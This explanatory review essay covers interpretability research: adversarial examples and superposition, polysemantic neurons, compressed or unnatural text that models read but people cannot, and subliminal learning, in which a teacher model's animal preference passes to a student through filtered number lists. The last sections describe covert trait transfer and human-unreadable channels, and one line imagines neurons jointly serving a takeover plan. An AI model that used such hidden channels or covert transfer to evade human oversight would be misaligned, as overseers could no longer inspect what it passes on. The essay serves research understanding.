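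In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used only the overlaps between features to predict which attack should work best. In toy networks, attacks found by the usual method pointed close to the predicted direction, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions give 0. When a toy network had enough room to keep all its classes at right angles to one another, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

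The toy networks also suggest why attacks transfer from one network to another. When the inputs were statistically independent, each network arranged its features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and 98% transferred. So two networks could share a weakness because they learned from similar data, even if the data contained no fragile pattern.

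In real image classifiers, overlaps between features predict an attack's effects better when the network has to pack its features more tightly. Stevinson and colleagues forced a CIFAR-10 network to pass everything through a narrow layer before its final answer. When that layer had two numbers for ten classes, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers the correlation was only 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause, and they present their account as an addition to the earlier ones.

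Gorton and Lewis think superposition also explains the relabelling result, because the changes would encode overlapping combinations of things the network uses for good reasons. This is a theory, and they did not run the experiment to test it. If they are right, the changes still carry real information about the class, but it is doubtful that this information comes from patterns no person has thought of.

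Freiesleben cites Ilyas and colleagues as evidence that networks learn some concepts that people don't use. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that networks rely on distinctions in photographs that people cannot see, and that these distinctions also help them classify new photographs. Nobody has shown that a typical fragile feature is a single coherent concept, let alone one that people could not understand if someone described it to them. Freiesleben also notes that some attacks use pictures unlike anything in the data, so the network has to extrapolate and may simply get them wrong.

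### Patterns in unaltered photographs

Adversarial examples are artificial, so it matters whether fragile patterns also affect how networks classify ordinary photographs. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.0% of them, as one would expect if fragile patterns usually help. On another 4.3% (2,140 photographs), only the adversarially trained network was right, and the researchers suspected that fragile patterns had misled the ordinary one.

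When the researchers removed the finest detail from those 2,140 photographs, the ordinary network got 31.8% of them right. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had selected photographs that the network got wrong, so any change could only raise the score.

They also moved the fine detail of these photographs onto others that both networks classified correctly. If the detail contained a misleading pattern that worked by itself, the receiving photographs should sometimes have gotten the same wrong answer. This happened in 0.17% of cases. The test was hard to pass because the receiving photographs had strong evidence for the right answer, but the result still suggests that the fine detail misleads the network only in combination with the rest of its own photograph. If a concept has to be a unit of information that a network can reuse, these patterns are poor candidates.

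Small shifts changed which photographs were affected but not how many. After cropping 2% from the edges, about a third of the 2,140 photographs were no longer affected, and a similar number of others became affected.

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) also used unaltered pixels, but masked as much of each picture as possible while the network stayed confident in its answer. CIFAR-10 networks remained confident with 95% of a picture masked, which leaves about 51 of its 1,024 pixels. People could find nothing recognisable in the pixels that were left.

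Networks trained on fragments of only 51 of a picture's 1,024 pixels could reach high accuracy on test pictures. On ImageNet, pixels from the border of the photographs were enough for both training and testing. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* therefore calls the fragments valid statistical patterns of the benchmark. The test accuracy is stronger evidence than a network's answer to a chosen fragment, because there are more than 10<sup>86</sup> ways to keep 51 pixels out of 1,024, and someone who can search through them may well find a set that triggers almost any answer.

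These patterns do predict the class in the data, but they are probably not valid evidence for someone who wants to know what is in the picture. A border may predict the class because photographers tend to take certain things against certain backgrounds. The model would then be using a kind of clue that people know, in a form they don't recognize. The same work found that combining several networks, or hiding random pixels during training, reduces the problem.

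### Pictures that a network treats as the same

A network can also differ from people in what it ignores. *MAME* defines metamers as inputs that differ physically but that a given system processes as equivalent. For example, a neuron that only adds two pixel values outputs 8 whether the values are 3 and 5 or 7 and 1, so nothing after it can distinguish these inputs.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, searched for metamers of whole networks, for both pictures and sounds. They recorded the activations that a natural picture produced at one stage of a network, then adjusted a different picture until its activations at that stage matched. If the network had ignored only what people ignore, people should have seen the same object in both pictures. When the researchers matched a late stage,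 people often could not recognise the new pictures at all.

Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too, and tended to fail on the same ones as people. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network rather than common to all good classifiers. An unrecognisable metamer is also weak evidence of an unfamiliar concept, because it shows only that the network ignores a distinction that people make.

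*MAME* adjusts pictures in response to people's judgements to find out directly which differences people fail to notice. Comparing those with the differences a network is insensitive to would be fairer than asking only whether people can recognise the network's metamers.

### Can people guess the machine's answer?

People can partly predict how a network will label a nonsense picture, which suggests that the patterns it uses are not wholly alien to human vision. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports eight experiments on five sets of adversarial images. People were asked to pick the machine's label from a list that included wrong ones. They chose it more often than chance, even for images that earlier researchers had described as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

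People could guess the network's labels more often than chance without seeing what it detects. Someone looking at yellow and black stripes might choose "school bus" over "teapot" because of the colours, though the picture looks nothing like a bus. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) considers the guessing results alongside those of Ilyas and colleagues, and suggests two possible reasons why people don't recognise fragile features: our eyes may not be sharp enough, or we may be unable to grasp patterns spread across a whole image. A magnifying tool could help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

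*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, a 2020 reply to Zhou and Firestone, reanalysed their data and added five experiments. It found that agreement between people and networks was much weaker and more variable than Zhou and Firestone had reported, and that it depended on which images and wrong labels the experimenters chose. Some well-known ways of making adversarial images produced no agreement.

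## Is a neuron that responds to unrelated things mixing concepts?

Unlike fragile patterns, which people can't see, some neurons are puzzling even though everything that activates them is visible. The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. It responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* recounts that Nick Cammarata and others, working under Chris Olah, presented this neuron in 2020 as a textbook case of unrelated concepts mixed in one unit.

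Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem to people to be unrelated. The 2020 group hoped to understand networks by tracing how each neuron feeds into the next, and polysemantic neurons made this harder. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, a strong connection from it to a later neuron might concern either one. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) calls this a significant barrier to the original project.

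A neuron that seems to mix unrelated things may really mix them, or it may detect one property that people have overlooked. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that the cat and car neuron mixes the two and does not respond to a feature they share. In October 2026 Cammarata, who had moved to Goodfire, argued for the second explanation.

### Five concepts in two neurons

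Superposition became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, because a network with more features than neurons has to use some neurons for several features. Suppose a network has two neurons and must keep track of five concepts. It can give each concept its own direction, with a fifth of a turn between neighbours:

| Concept in the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1 | 0 |
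| Cat | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Car | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Piano | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Tree | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neuron 2 is active for both cats and cars, so it looks polysemantic on its own. Later parts of the network can still tell cats from cars by using both neurons. To check for a cat, they multiply the two activations by the cat's own two numbers and add the results. The total is 1 for a picture of a cat and 0.31 for a picture of a car. If the network ignores every total below 0.5, it gets all five pictures right.

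This encoding fails when a picture contains both a cat and a tree. The activations add up to 0.62 for neuron 1 and 0 for neuron 2, so the readings are 0.62 for an apple and only 0.19 each for the cat and the tree. The network misses the cat and the tree and detects an apple that isn't there. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a similar example, where a dog and a heart together look like an apple.

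Superposition works well only for concepts that rarely appear together. If two concepts each appear in one picture in a hundred, independently of each other, they share a picture once in ten thousand. The concepts need not be similar, so under this theory we should expect strange mixtures. Superposition could also let a network represent far more features. According to *What are polysemantic neurons*, n neurons have room for roughly e<sup>Cn</sup> overlapping features, where C depends on how much overlap the network can tolerate, compared with only n features if each neuron represents one.

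However, a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that a network uses superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* criticizes many researchers for treating the two as the same thing. Suppose a network with two neurons has only two concepts to store, and represents a cat by (0.71, 0.71) and a car by (0.71, −0.71). Neuron 1 responds equally to both. But the network has as many neurons as concepts, and the two directions are at right angles, so the concepts never interfere. Neuron 1 responds to both only because the concepts' directions don't line up with individual neurons.

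### A cat, a car and a pool table

Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, quoted at length in the newsletter thezvi, describes how he opened the grid of cat and car pictures, which he had seen hundreds of times, and wondered for a few seconds what one thing the neuron might detect. He decided it was a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to the faces of foxes but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose or shape shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

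He thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns one pattern during training, then extends to related patterns, and then to others related to those. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy". It then extended to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is small, but someone who saw only the first and last patterns would think them unrelated. Training might do this because an output that helps to predict the words after "diy" should also help after "do it yourself".

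Superposition and recursive generalization therefore make opposite predictions about which things share a neuron. Superposition predicts that unrelated things share one because they rarely occur together, while recursive generalization predicts that things share one because the network can treat them alike.

Another of Cammarata's examples, a neuron in a frontier language model, responded to "pr" in several forms, though it first looked like a clear case of superposition. It responded mostly to "pr" itself, but also to some Bengali and to web addresses containing strings in Base64, a code that writes any data in letters, digits and a few symbols. When he decoded the strings, he found words containing "pr", and the Bengali also gave "pr" when translated. Base64 turns "price" into "cHJpY2U=", and any text that starts with "pr" and another lower-case letter starts with "cHJ" once encoded. A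 network trained on enough web addresses could learn that link, but few people would notice it.

In these cases the observer lacked something ordinary, such as a decoder, knowledge of Bengali or the habit of describing pictures by shape. Once Cammarata had it, the concept was familiar. He also reports neurons for feelings and social cues, including one for the righteousness people feel when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. English has no word for that feeling, but most people will understand it immediately. If his descriptions are right, much of what seems strange inside networks comes from concepts that people already have or can learn in one sentence.

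### From 2% to 90%

Cammarata believes that most neurons in modern language models have one central concept. His main figures come from a preliminary audit of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. The audit counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", because they can do different jobs. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

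He also returned to GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, his project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of them. Using modern AI tools, he now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

As thezvi points out, the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, and the project then measured how much of the variation in the neuron's activations the explanation accounted for. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations accounted for more than half of the variation for 5,203 neurons, which is the source of the 1.7% figure.

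A neuron can fail that test and still respond most strongly to one concept. Suppose we record a neuron's activations on 1,000 words. Ten of the words are about sailing, and each gives an activation of 10. Another 200 words with no obvious theme each give an activation of 3, and the rest give 0. "Sailing" describes all the strongest activations, but it accounts for only 38% of the variation because there are so many weak ones. The 2023 measure would count this neuron as unexplained, while someone who looked mainly at the strongest activations would call it a sailing neuron.

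Sampling error is a minor issue here, since a random sample of 500 puts the 70% within about four percentage points. How strictly Cammarata judged each neuron matters more, and HeadTopics notes that the Qwen figures depend on the thresholds he chose. Counting poles also helps, because a neuron that responds to two unrelated things, one at each end, counts as two clean poles. Qwen3-32B is also much larger than GPT-2 XL, and Cammarata argues that larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise.

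Some of the improvement is probably real, since the tools for describing neurons have become much better. Choi, Huang and colleagues had already published descriptions of every neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). Those descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures.

Whether weak activations should count is partly an empirical question. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared neurons in the language model Gemma 3 4B with the features of a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate one layer of the first with many features, few of them active at once. The test measured how easily a judge could tell one unit's examples from another's. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came only from the strongest activations, but noticeably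 worse when they came from the whole range. Over the whole range, the neurons' activations fell into several groups that each made sense separately.

So the same neuron can have one meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is weakly active. The strong activations seem to account for most of a layer's effect on the model's predictions. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in a layer and added a small learned correction, the predictions stayed closer to the original model's than when a transcoder replaced the layer. This supports Cammarata's emphasis on neurons' main jobs, although the weaker meanings still exist.

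### What counts as one meaning?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

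Cammarata's wording partly supports this objection. When a neuron has several meanings, he would group them and still count the neuron as a single unit. That may be a sensible way to study networks, but it also makes the audit easier to pass. A long enough chain of small steps can connect almost any two ideas, so the result can depend on how many steps an auditor will accept.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, finds five different criteria for "one meaning" in current research:

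- The unit responds to a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description in ordinary language fits its behaviour.
- It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
- Researchers cannot split it into smaller components.

A unit can meet one of these and fail another. The "iy" neuron responds to a mixed set of inputs if we go by spelling, but it could still play a single causal role if it affects later layers the same way each time. The V-shape neuron has a short description, but it reliably detects V shapes only if it responds to nearly all of them, including a plain V drawn on a blank page.

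### Fitting old cases or predicting new ones

A description written after seeing the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly can fit them by luck. If "contains a V shape" is true of 40% of all pictures, it has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of fitting eight unrelated pictures. But someone who tries 1,000 independent descriptions, each true of 40% of pictures, has a 48% chance of finding at least one that fits all eight. A description that fit only by luck has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of also fitting eight new pictures.

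Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates Cammarata's idea with an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, all of which come from Italy. Italy produces so many things, though, that "made in Italy" would fit many random lists. A test of this explanation would need to check that the neuron doesn't respond to a German sports car but does respond to an Italian product that wasn't on the list.

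*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found that many neurons respond to several distinct patterns, and that forcing a single description onto a neuron tends to produce a vague generalization. The paper's system looks for those patterns separately.

The V shape is a better explanation than "made in Italy" because it also implies that round shapes should inhibit the neuron, and they do. But "V shape" still needs a definition that doesn't depend on how the neuron responds. A dobermann's head is fairly pointed too, and one could easily have counted it as a success if the neuron had responded to it. Astral Codex Ten quotes an earlier description of the neuron that includes cat legs as well as cat faces and car fronts, and legs are less obviously V-shaped. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what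 they have in common.

A fair test would compare two descriptions of the neuron, "V shape" and "cat faces or car fronts". People who had never seen the pictures that activate the neuron most would use each description to predict its response to new pictures, including V-shaped objects that are neither cats nor cars, and cats photographed from behind. If the neuron responded more strongly to a cat than to an equally V-shaped flame, the V shape would explain only part of its response.

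*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a test of this kind on language models. For each of 100 random neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description based on the texts that activated the neuron most. It then used only that description to sort 20 new examples by whether they activated the neuron, as half of them did. It got 86.6% right for a network that allows only a few neurons to be active at once. That was 43% better than its score for an ordinary network with the same loss, which works out at about 61%. Guessing would give 50%.

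The ordinary network did poorly, which counts against the idea that every network's neurons are clean as they stand. But GPT-4o-mini is a weak model by current standards, and a better one might have found better descriptions. The comparison also suggests that designers can make neurons easier to interpret by changing how the network is built.

### From neurons to circuits

Nanda also argues that even if we understand some of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that we haven't missed something, such as what it does in combination with other neurons. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active at the same time as a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, too many for anyone to check one by one.

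Cammarata expects neurons to get easier to understand as more of them are explained, as in a crossword, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing. He now also thinks of neurons less as nouns and more as gates that control what passes through the network. On that view, a neuron's connections are part of its meaning, so a label such as "V shape" only partly describes it.

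Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described with as few active neurons as sparse autoencoder features. They could therefore trace circuits, the chains of neurons that produce a particular behaviour, without first training a second network. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, so even a neuron with several meanings may be unambiguous on any one input.

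Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders often learn features that closely match a single neuron. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these features made up 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. They were also more stable across training runs. When the researchers trained two transcoders with about 32,000 features from different random starts, around 94% of the neuron-like features in one had a close match in the other, compared with about 9% of the rest. A feature that appears in only one run may reflect the transcoder more than the model.

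But they found few neuron-like features in early layers, where older evidence for superposition is also strongest. *Finding neurons in a haystack* (2023) reported early neurons that respond to many unrelated short sequences of words. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for 1,500 common two-word phrases. For 76% of them, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase. The figure for single neurons was close to zero, although a neuron's activation was usually a good statistical clue that the phrase was present. The model evidently has information about these phrases but does not represent them with single neurons.

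*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons and to split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. So Cammarata may be right about neuron 4e:55 but not about every neuron in InceptionV1. The case that a neuron has one main meaning is strongest for high activations in the later layers of large language models.

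None of this shows whether networks have concepts that people lack. Cammarata lists several reasons why a neuron may have no good explanation, including bad tools, bad explanations, poor learning and superposition. A concept unknown to people would look the same at first, so the 2 to 4% of poles he doesn't understand are a reasonable place to look for one. The 90% with familiar labels could also contain some, if those labels fit only roughly, as Hewitt and colleagues would expect.

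## Can text that people find unreadable carry meaning for a model?

People can see some unexplained behaviour without looking inside a network, because it appears in the text that models read and write. An early case came from DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI introduced in 2022. When users asked for a picture with words in it, the letters usually formed gibberish.

Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, reported that some of the gibberish text in the model's images worked as a prompt. They asked for a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, and then typed the nonsense from the subtitles back into the model. "Vicootes" produced pictures of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced pictures of birds. When they joined the bird phrase to another that seemed to mean bugs, using the word "eating", some of the pictures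 showed birds eating bugs. They concluded that the model seemed to have a hidden vocabulary.

The evidence for a vocabulary was weak. Daras and Dimakis acknowledged that the phrase for bugs produced bugs only about half the time, and that they had to try many strings to find a few that worked. VICE's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand* quotes another researcher, Benjamin Hilton, who added "3D render" to the phrase and got sea creatures and rocks. A real word for bugs should keep its meaning when the picture's style changes. Hilton thought the results looked more like random noise than a language.

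There were also simpler explanations. The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, pointed out that "Apoploe" resembles Apodidae, the Latin name for the family of birds that includes swifts. DALL-E 2 had learned from text in many languages, split into tokens. The usual way to choose tokens is to start with single characters and repeatedly join the pair that most often occurs together. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare or invented words are split into several. An invented word that shares pieces with the names of birds could therefore end up near them in the model's concept space. DALL-E 2 also had no way to flag a prompt as meaningless, so it drew something for every prompt.

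Daras and Dimakis suspected something similar, that their phrases were adversarial examples for CLIP, the network that converted prompts into activations for the image generator. Outside researchers could not inspect the model to check. None of these explanations accounts for all the results, since removing single letters from the gibberish changed the pictures in quite specific ways. But even if DALL-E 2 had its own words, the ones Daras and Dimakis found stood for vegetables, birds and bugs, which are familiar concepts.

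### Shorthand for a machine reader

More recent experiments measure how much a model can learn from unreadable text. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compress documents for a non-human reader, and called the result BabelTele. They told the models to choose the densest words from any human language, replace grammar with emoji and mathematical symbols where that helped, and keep every detail. The writer and reader had no extra training and no shared codebook.

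One of their examples is a Chinese court judgment about the sale of a flat. In the compressed version, the buyer is π, the developer is Δ1, and an arrow means one thing follows from another. English abbreviations alternate with Chinese legal terms, and a cross marks an argument the court rejected. Most people would find it very hard to read, but someone who knew both languages and some law could probably work out much of it. American lawyers, for example, already write π for the plaintiff and Δ for the defendant.

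To measure how far BabelTele departs from ordinary writing, Zhu and colleagues calculated its perplexity. This is a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. If the text has N tokens and the model gives the i-th one probability p<sub>i</sub>, based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p<sub>i</sub>)

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options each time. For the language model Llama-3-8B, the original passages averaged a perplexity of 9.6, ordinary summaries averaged 11.3, and BabelTele averaged 176.6. Across eight models, BabelTele's perplexity was 14 to 22 times that of the originals.

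High perplexity doesn't show that a text means anything, because random typing would also score highly. Zhu and colleagues therefore tested comprehension with ten long passages and 30 multiple-choice questions. University students did worse when they read BabelTele instead of the original passages, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro remained accurate. According to a newsletter summary by arxiviq, in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, the students' accuracy fell from 56.1% to 35.8%, where guessing would give 25%. The summary gets at least one of the paper's other results wrong, however.

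This was a small test, and Zhu and colleagues don't say how many students took part. It also compared people who were new to the notation with a model trained on huge amounts of text in all the languages and symbols involved. The test shows that the students could not read BabelTele without preparation, but they might have done much better after an hour of practice.

### Who can read whose shorthand?

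In BabelTele's main result, a model kept 99.5% of its accuracy when the text was cut to 27.9% of its original length. That figure matches the best pairing of writer and reader in a larger test of 214 questions, where Claude answered 203 correctly from the original passages and 202 from its own compressed versions. In the worst pairing, where DeepSeek read text that Kimi had compressed, only 73.8% of the accuracy remained.

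If each model were using a private code, it should understand its own text best. The results for all 36 combinations of six writers and six readers make it possible to check this. The table gives the accuracy that remained, as a percentage of the reader's accuracy on the original passages:

| Writer | Read by the same model | Read by the other five (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 99.5% | 95.3% |
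| GPT | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini | 90.9% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek | 83.2% | 87.3% |
| Qwen | 78.7% | 83.0% |
| Kimi | 73.9% | 76.6% |

Three of the six models lost more accuracy on their own text than the other models did on average. Kimi kept 73.9% of its accuracy when it read its own text, but 96.0% when it read GPT's. The quality of the writing mattered much more than whether the writer and reader were the same model. We would expect this pattern if the models shared a notation and some wrote it more clearly than others.

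GPT-5.4's advantage may come partly from compressing less. In a test on other documents, it removed about 75% of the length, while Gemini removed more than 95%. Larger models were not consistently better at reading the compressed text. When Zhu and colleagues gave Gemini's compressed text to Qwen models, one with 27 billion weights kept 88.3% of its accuracy and one with 397 billion kept 85.1%.

Dense text can take models more effort to read, as it does people. Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, and they often wrote more of it after reading BabelTele. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek wrote more than five times as much reasoning after reading Kimi's BabelTele as after reading the original texts. GPT wrote only 7% more after reading Claude's.

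Much of the saving is also possible with readable text. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, Gemini answered 64.8% of questions correctly with the original text, 62.5% with BabelTele and 61.1% with plain summaries about as long as the BabelTele versions. BabelTele's advantage over summaries was larger when the text was compressed more, particularly for records of council meetings.

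These results show that a text can be nearly unreadable to most people and still give a model most of the information it needs. They don't reveal any new concepts, because BabelTele consists of human words, abbreviations and symbols, and the models used it to answer ordinary questions about the passages. BabelTele is unfamiliar because it combines more human conventions than almost anyone has learned.

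### Text that looks like a software fault

People could probably learn to read BabelTele, because a model wrote it with a reader in mind. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, studied text that nobody wrote. They shuffled the words of an English sentence, inserted exclamation marks, and then let a program change the result one token at a time. At each step the program tried many replacements and kept the one that made two small models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, most likely to reconstruct the original sentence. In symbols, for an original sentence S it searched for the string x that maximises

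Σ<sub>M</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> log P<sub>M</sub>(S | x, t)

where P<sub>M</sub> is the probability that model M produces S when it receives x and a task t, such as translating x into plain English.

One of the originals says that Carly collected seven starfish with five arms each and one seastar with 14 arms. The version the search produced includes "algebra dinner!", pieces of computer code and part of a German word, but also "seastar", "starfish", "arms" and all three numbers.

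Duan and colleagues then asked models ordinary English questions about such strings. One set of questions concerned facts about invented people and things, so that a model could not answer from memory. The other consisted of 100 easy arithmetic problems. For comparison, the models also got the text from which the search had started, with its shuffled words and exclamation marks. The averages below are for five models that had played no part in the search, including GPT-4o:

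| Text given to the model | Invented facts | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words and exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |
| Text after the search | 80% | 54% |

Models could answer about half of the factual questions from shuffled text, so much of what looks like understanding gibberish is only finding keywords. But the search improved on shuffled text by 26 percentage points for facts and 27 for arithmetic. It somehow made the text easier for models to use, including models not used in the search, although the result looked even worse to people.

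Arithmetic was harder because the answer depends on how the words fit together. Carly's animals have 7 × 5 + 14 = 49 arms. A model that found all three numbers but attached them to the wrong animals might calculate 7 + 5 × 14 = 77.

To see which parts of the text mattered, Duan and colleagues removed one token at a time and measured how much the model's final activations changed. The tokens that also appeared in the original sentence mostly had the largest effects. When they decoded activations from the middle of the network, some words were back in their original order. For example, the activations for the scrambled phrase "a monthly $500 salary Ruiz receives" decoded to text that included "receives a salary". The models were filtering out the noise and inferring how the remaining words belonged together. They also relied on the question to do this, since the activations for the scrambled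 text became much more like those for the original once the model had processed the question.

In another experiment, Duan and colleagues trained models to follow instructions using 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers. They replaced the instructions with unreadable versions but left the answers in plain English. In comparisons with models trained on readable instructions, a judge preferred these models 49.7% of the time, so the two groups were about equally good.

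Models trained on unreadable instructions could have learned a lot from the answers alone, so their results are weaker evidence than they seem that the models learned from the unreadable text. On a broad set of test questions, a model with 70 billion weights scored 0.760 after training on readable instructions, 0.748 on unreadable ones and 0.631 on blank ones. For a smaller model, Gemma-2-9B, the scores were 0.605, 0.605 and 0.582, so neither kind of instruction made much difference.

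A more convincing experiment tested whether training on unreadable text helps a model understand more of it. Models trained on unreadable arithmetic problems solved 31.8% of new unreadable problems, compared with 20.6% for models trained on the readable versions. The unreadable strings must have had something in common that the models could learn, though the models may only have learned to ignore the meaningless parts better.

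### Codes that agents invent together

BabelTele and the scrambled sentences both start from human language. Researchers who study emergent communication instead train programs, called agents, to cooperate and let them develop their own signals. Zhu and colleagues cite this as related work and describe the resulting codes as unreadable to people. The Conversation describes the public alarm in 2017 over Facebook chatbots that had supposedly invented a language.

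A small invented example shows why a code like this can work perfectly and still be hard to read. Suppose one agent sees an object in one of three colours and one of three shapes, then sends a message of two symbols, each A, B or C. A second agent uses the message to pick out the object, and training rewards both agents when the choice is right. There are nine objects and nine messages, so any of the 9! = 362,880 codes that give each object its own message earns a perfect score.

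A person would hope for a code in which one letter stands for the colour and the other for the shape. Only 72 of the codes work like this, because there are six ways to assign three letters to the colours, six ways to assign them to the shapes, and two possible orders. If training picked a perfect code at random, the chance of getting one of these 72 would be 1 in 5,040. In nearly all the others, AB might mean a red circle and AC a blue square, so we could not learn the colour or the shape from the A alone.

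The code is arbitrary, but the concepts behind it are still colour and shape. Anyone who watched the game for long enough could write a dictionary with nine entries. With ten properties of ten possible values each, the dictionary would need ten billion entries, and people could state the code only at impractical length. The agents would have trouble too, because they couldn't use an arbitrary code to work out the message for an object that never came up in training. Agents that must describe new combinations therefore have some reason to develop a more regular code, which would also be easier for people to work out.

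### A love of wolves in lists of numbers

In all these cases, an observer can at least tell what the message is about by comparing it with the original document or object. Cloud and colleagues discovered a stranger effect in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. One model's preference for an animal can pass to another through lists of numbers that have no apparent connection with animals. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models as follows:

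1. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, and asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They trained a student, which was the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

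The model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers at first, and in as many as 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Cloud and colleagues had also seen student models answer with phrases such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" after training only on numbers.

A person reading the numbers would find no reference to wolves, but the instruction must have changed them slightly. Schrodi and colleagues, whose work Nief and colleagues describe, found only a few places where the teacher's next digit differed from the one the same model would have predicted without the instruction. Excluding those digits from the student's training made the effect disappear.

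Zur and colleagues have suggested why a model's fondness for an animal would affect the digits it produces. A language model gives each possible token a score by comparing its activations with a direction for that token. There are far more tokens than activations, so the directions have to overlap, much as features do under superposition. Suppose the directions for "owl" and "087" overlap by 0.1. An instruction that raises the score of "owl" by 5 also raises the score of "087" by 0.5. This makes "087" about 1.65 times as likely as before, compared with a token whose score hasn't changed. The student might then learn the link in reverse, so that producing "087" more often also makes it more likely to say "owl".

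### Why imitation could transfer a trait

There is also a more general mathematical reason to expect an effect like this when the teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher differs from the student by a small change d in its weights, and that this change produces the trait. Take any unrelated input, and let g be the list of numbers that says how strongly the output depends on each weight. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about g · d. A training step that makes the student's output more like the teacher's changes the student's weights by

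η (g · d) g

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To find out how far this moves the student in the direction of d, we multiply it by d and get

η (g · d)²

Because a square can't be negative, a small step of imitation on any input either moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or leaves the distance between them unchanged.

A model with only two weights, both starting at 0, can illustrate this. The number it writes is the sum of the two weights, and its liking for wolves is the first weight. The teacher's weights are 0.2 and 0, so it writes 0.2 and its liking for wolves is also 0.2. The student trains only on the teacher's number. Training raises both of its weights equally until each is 0.1 and their sum is correct. This raises the student's liking for wolves from 0 to 0.1, although nothing in its training mentioned wolves.

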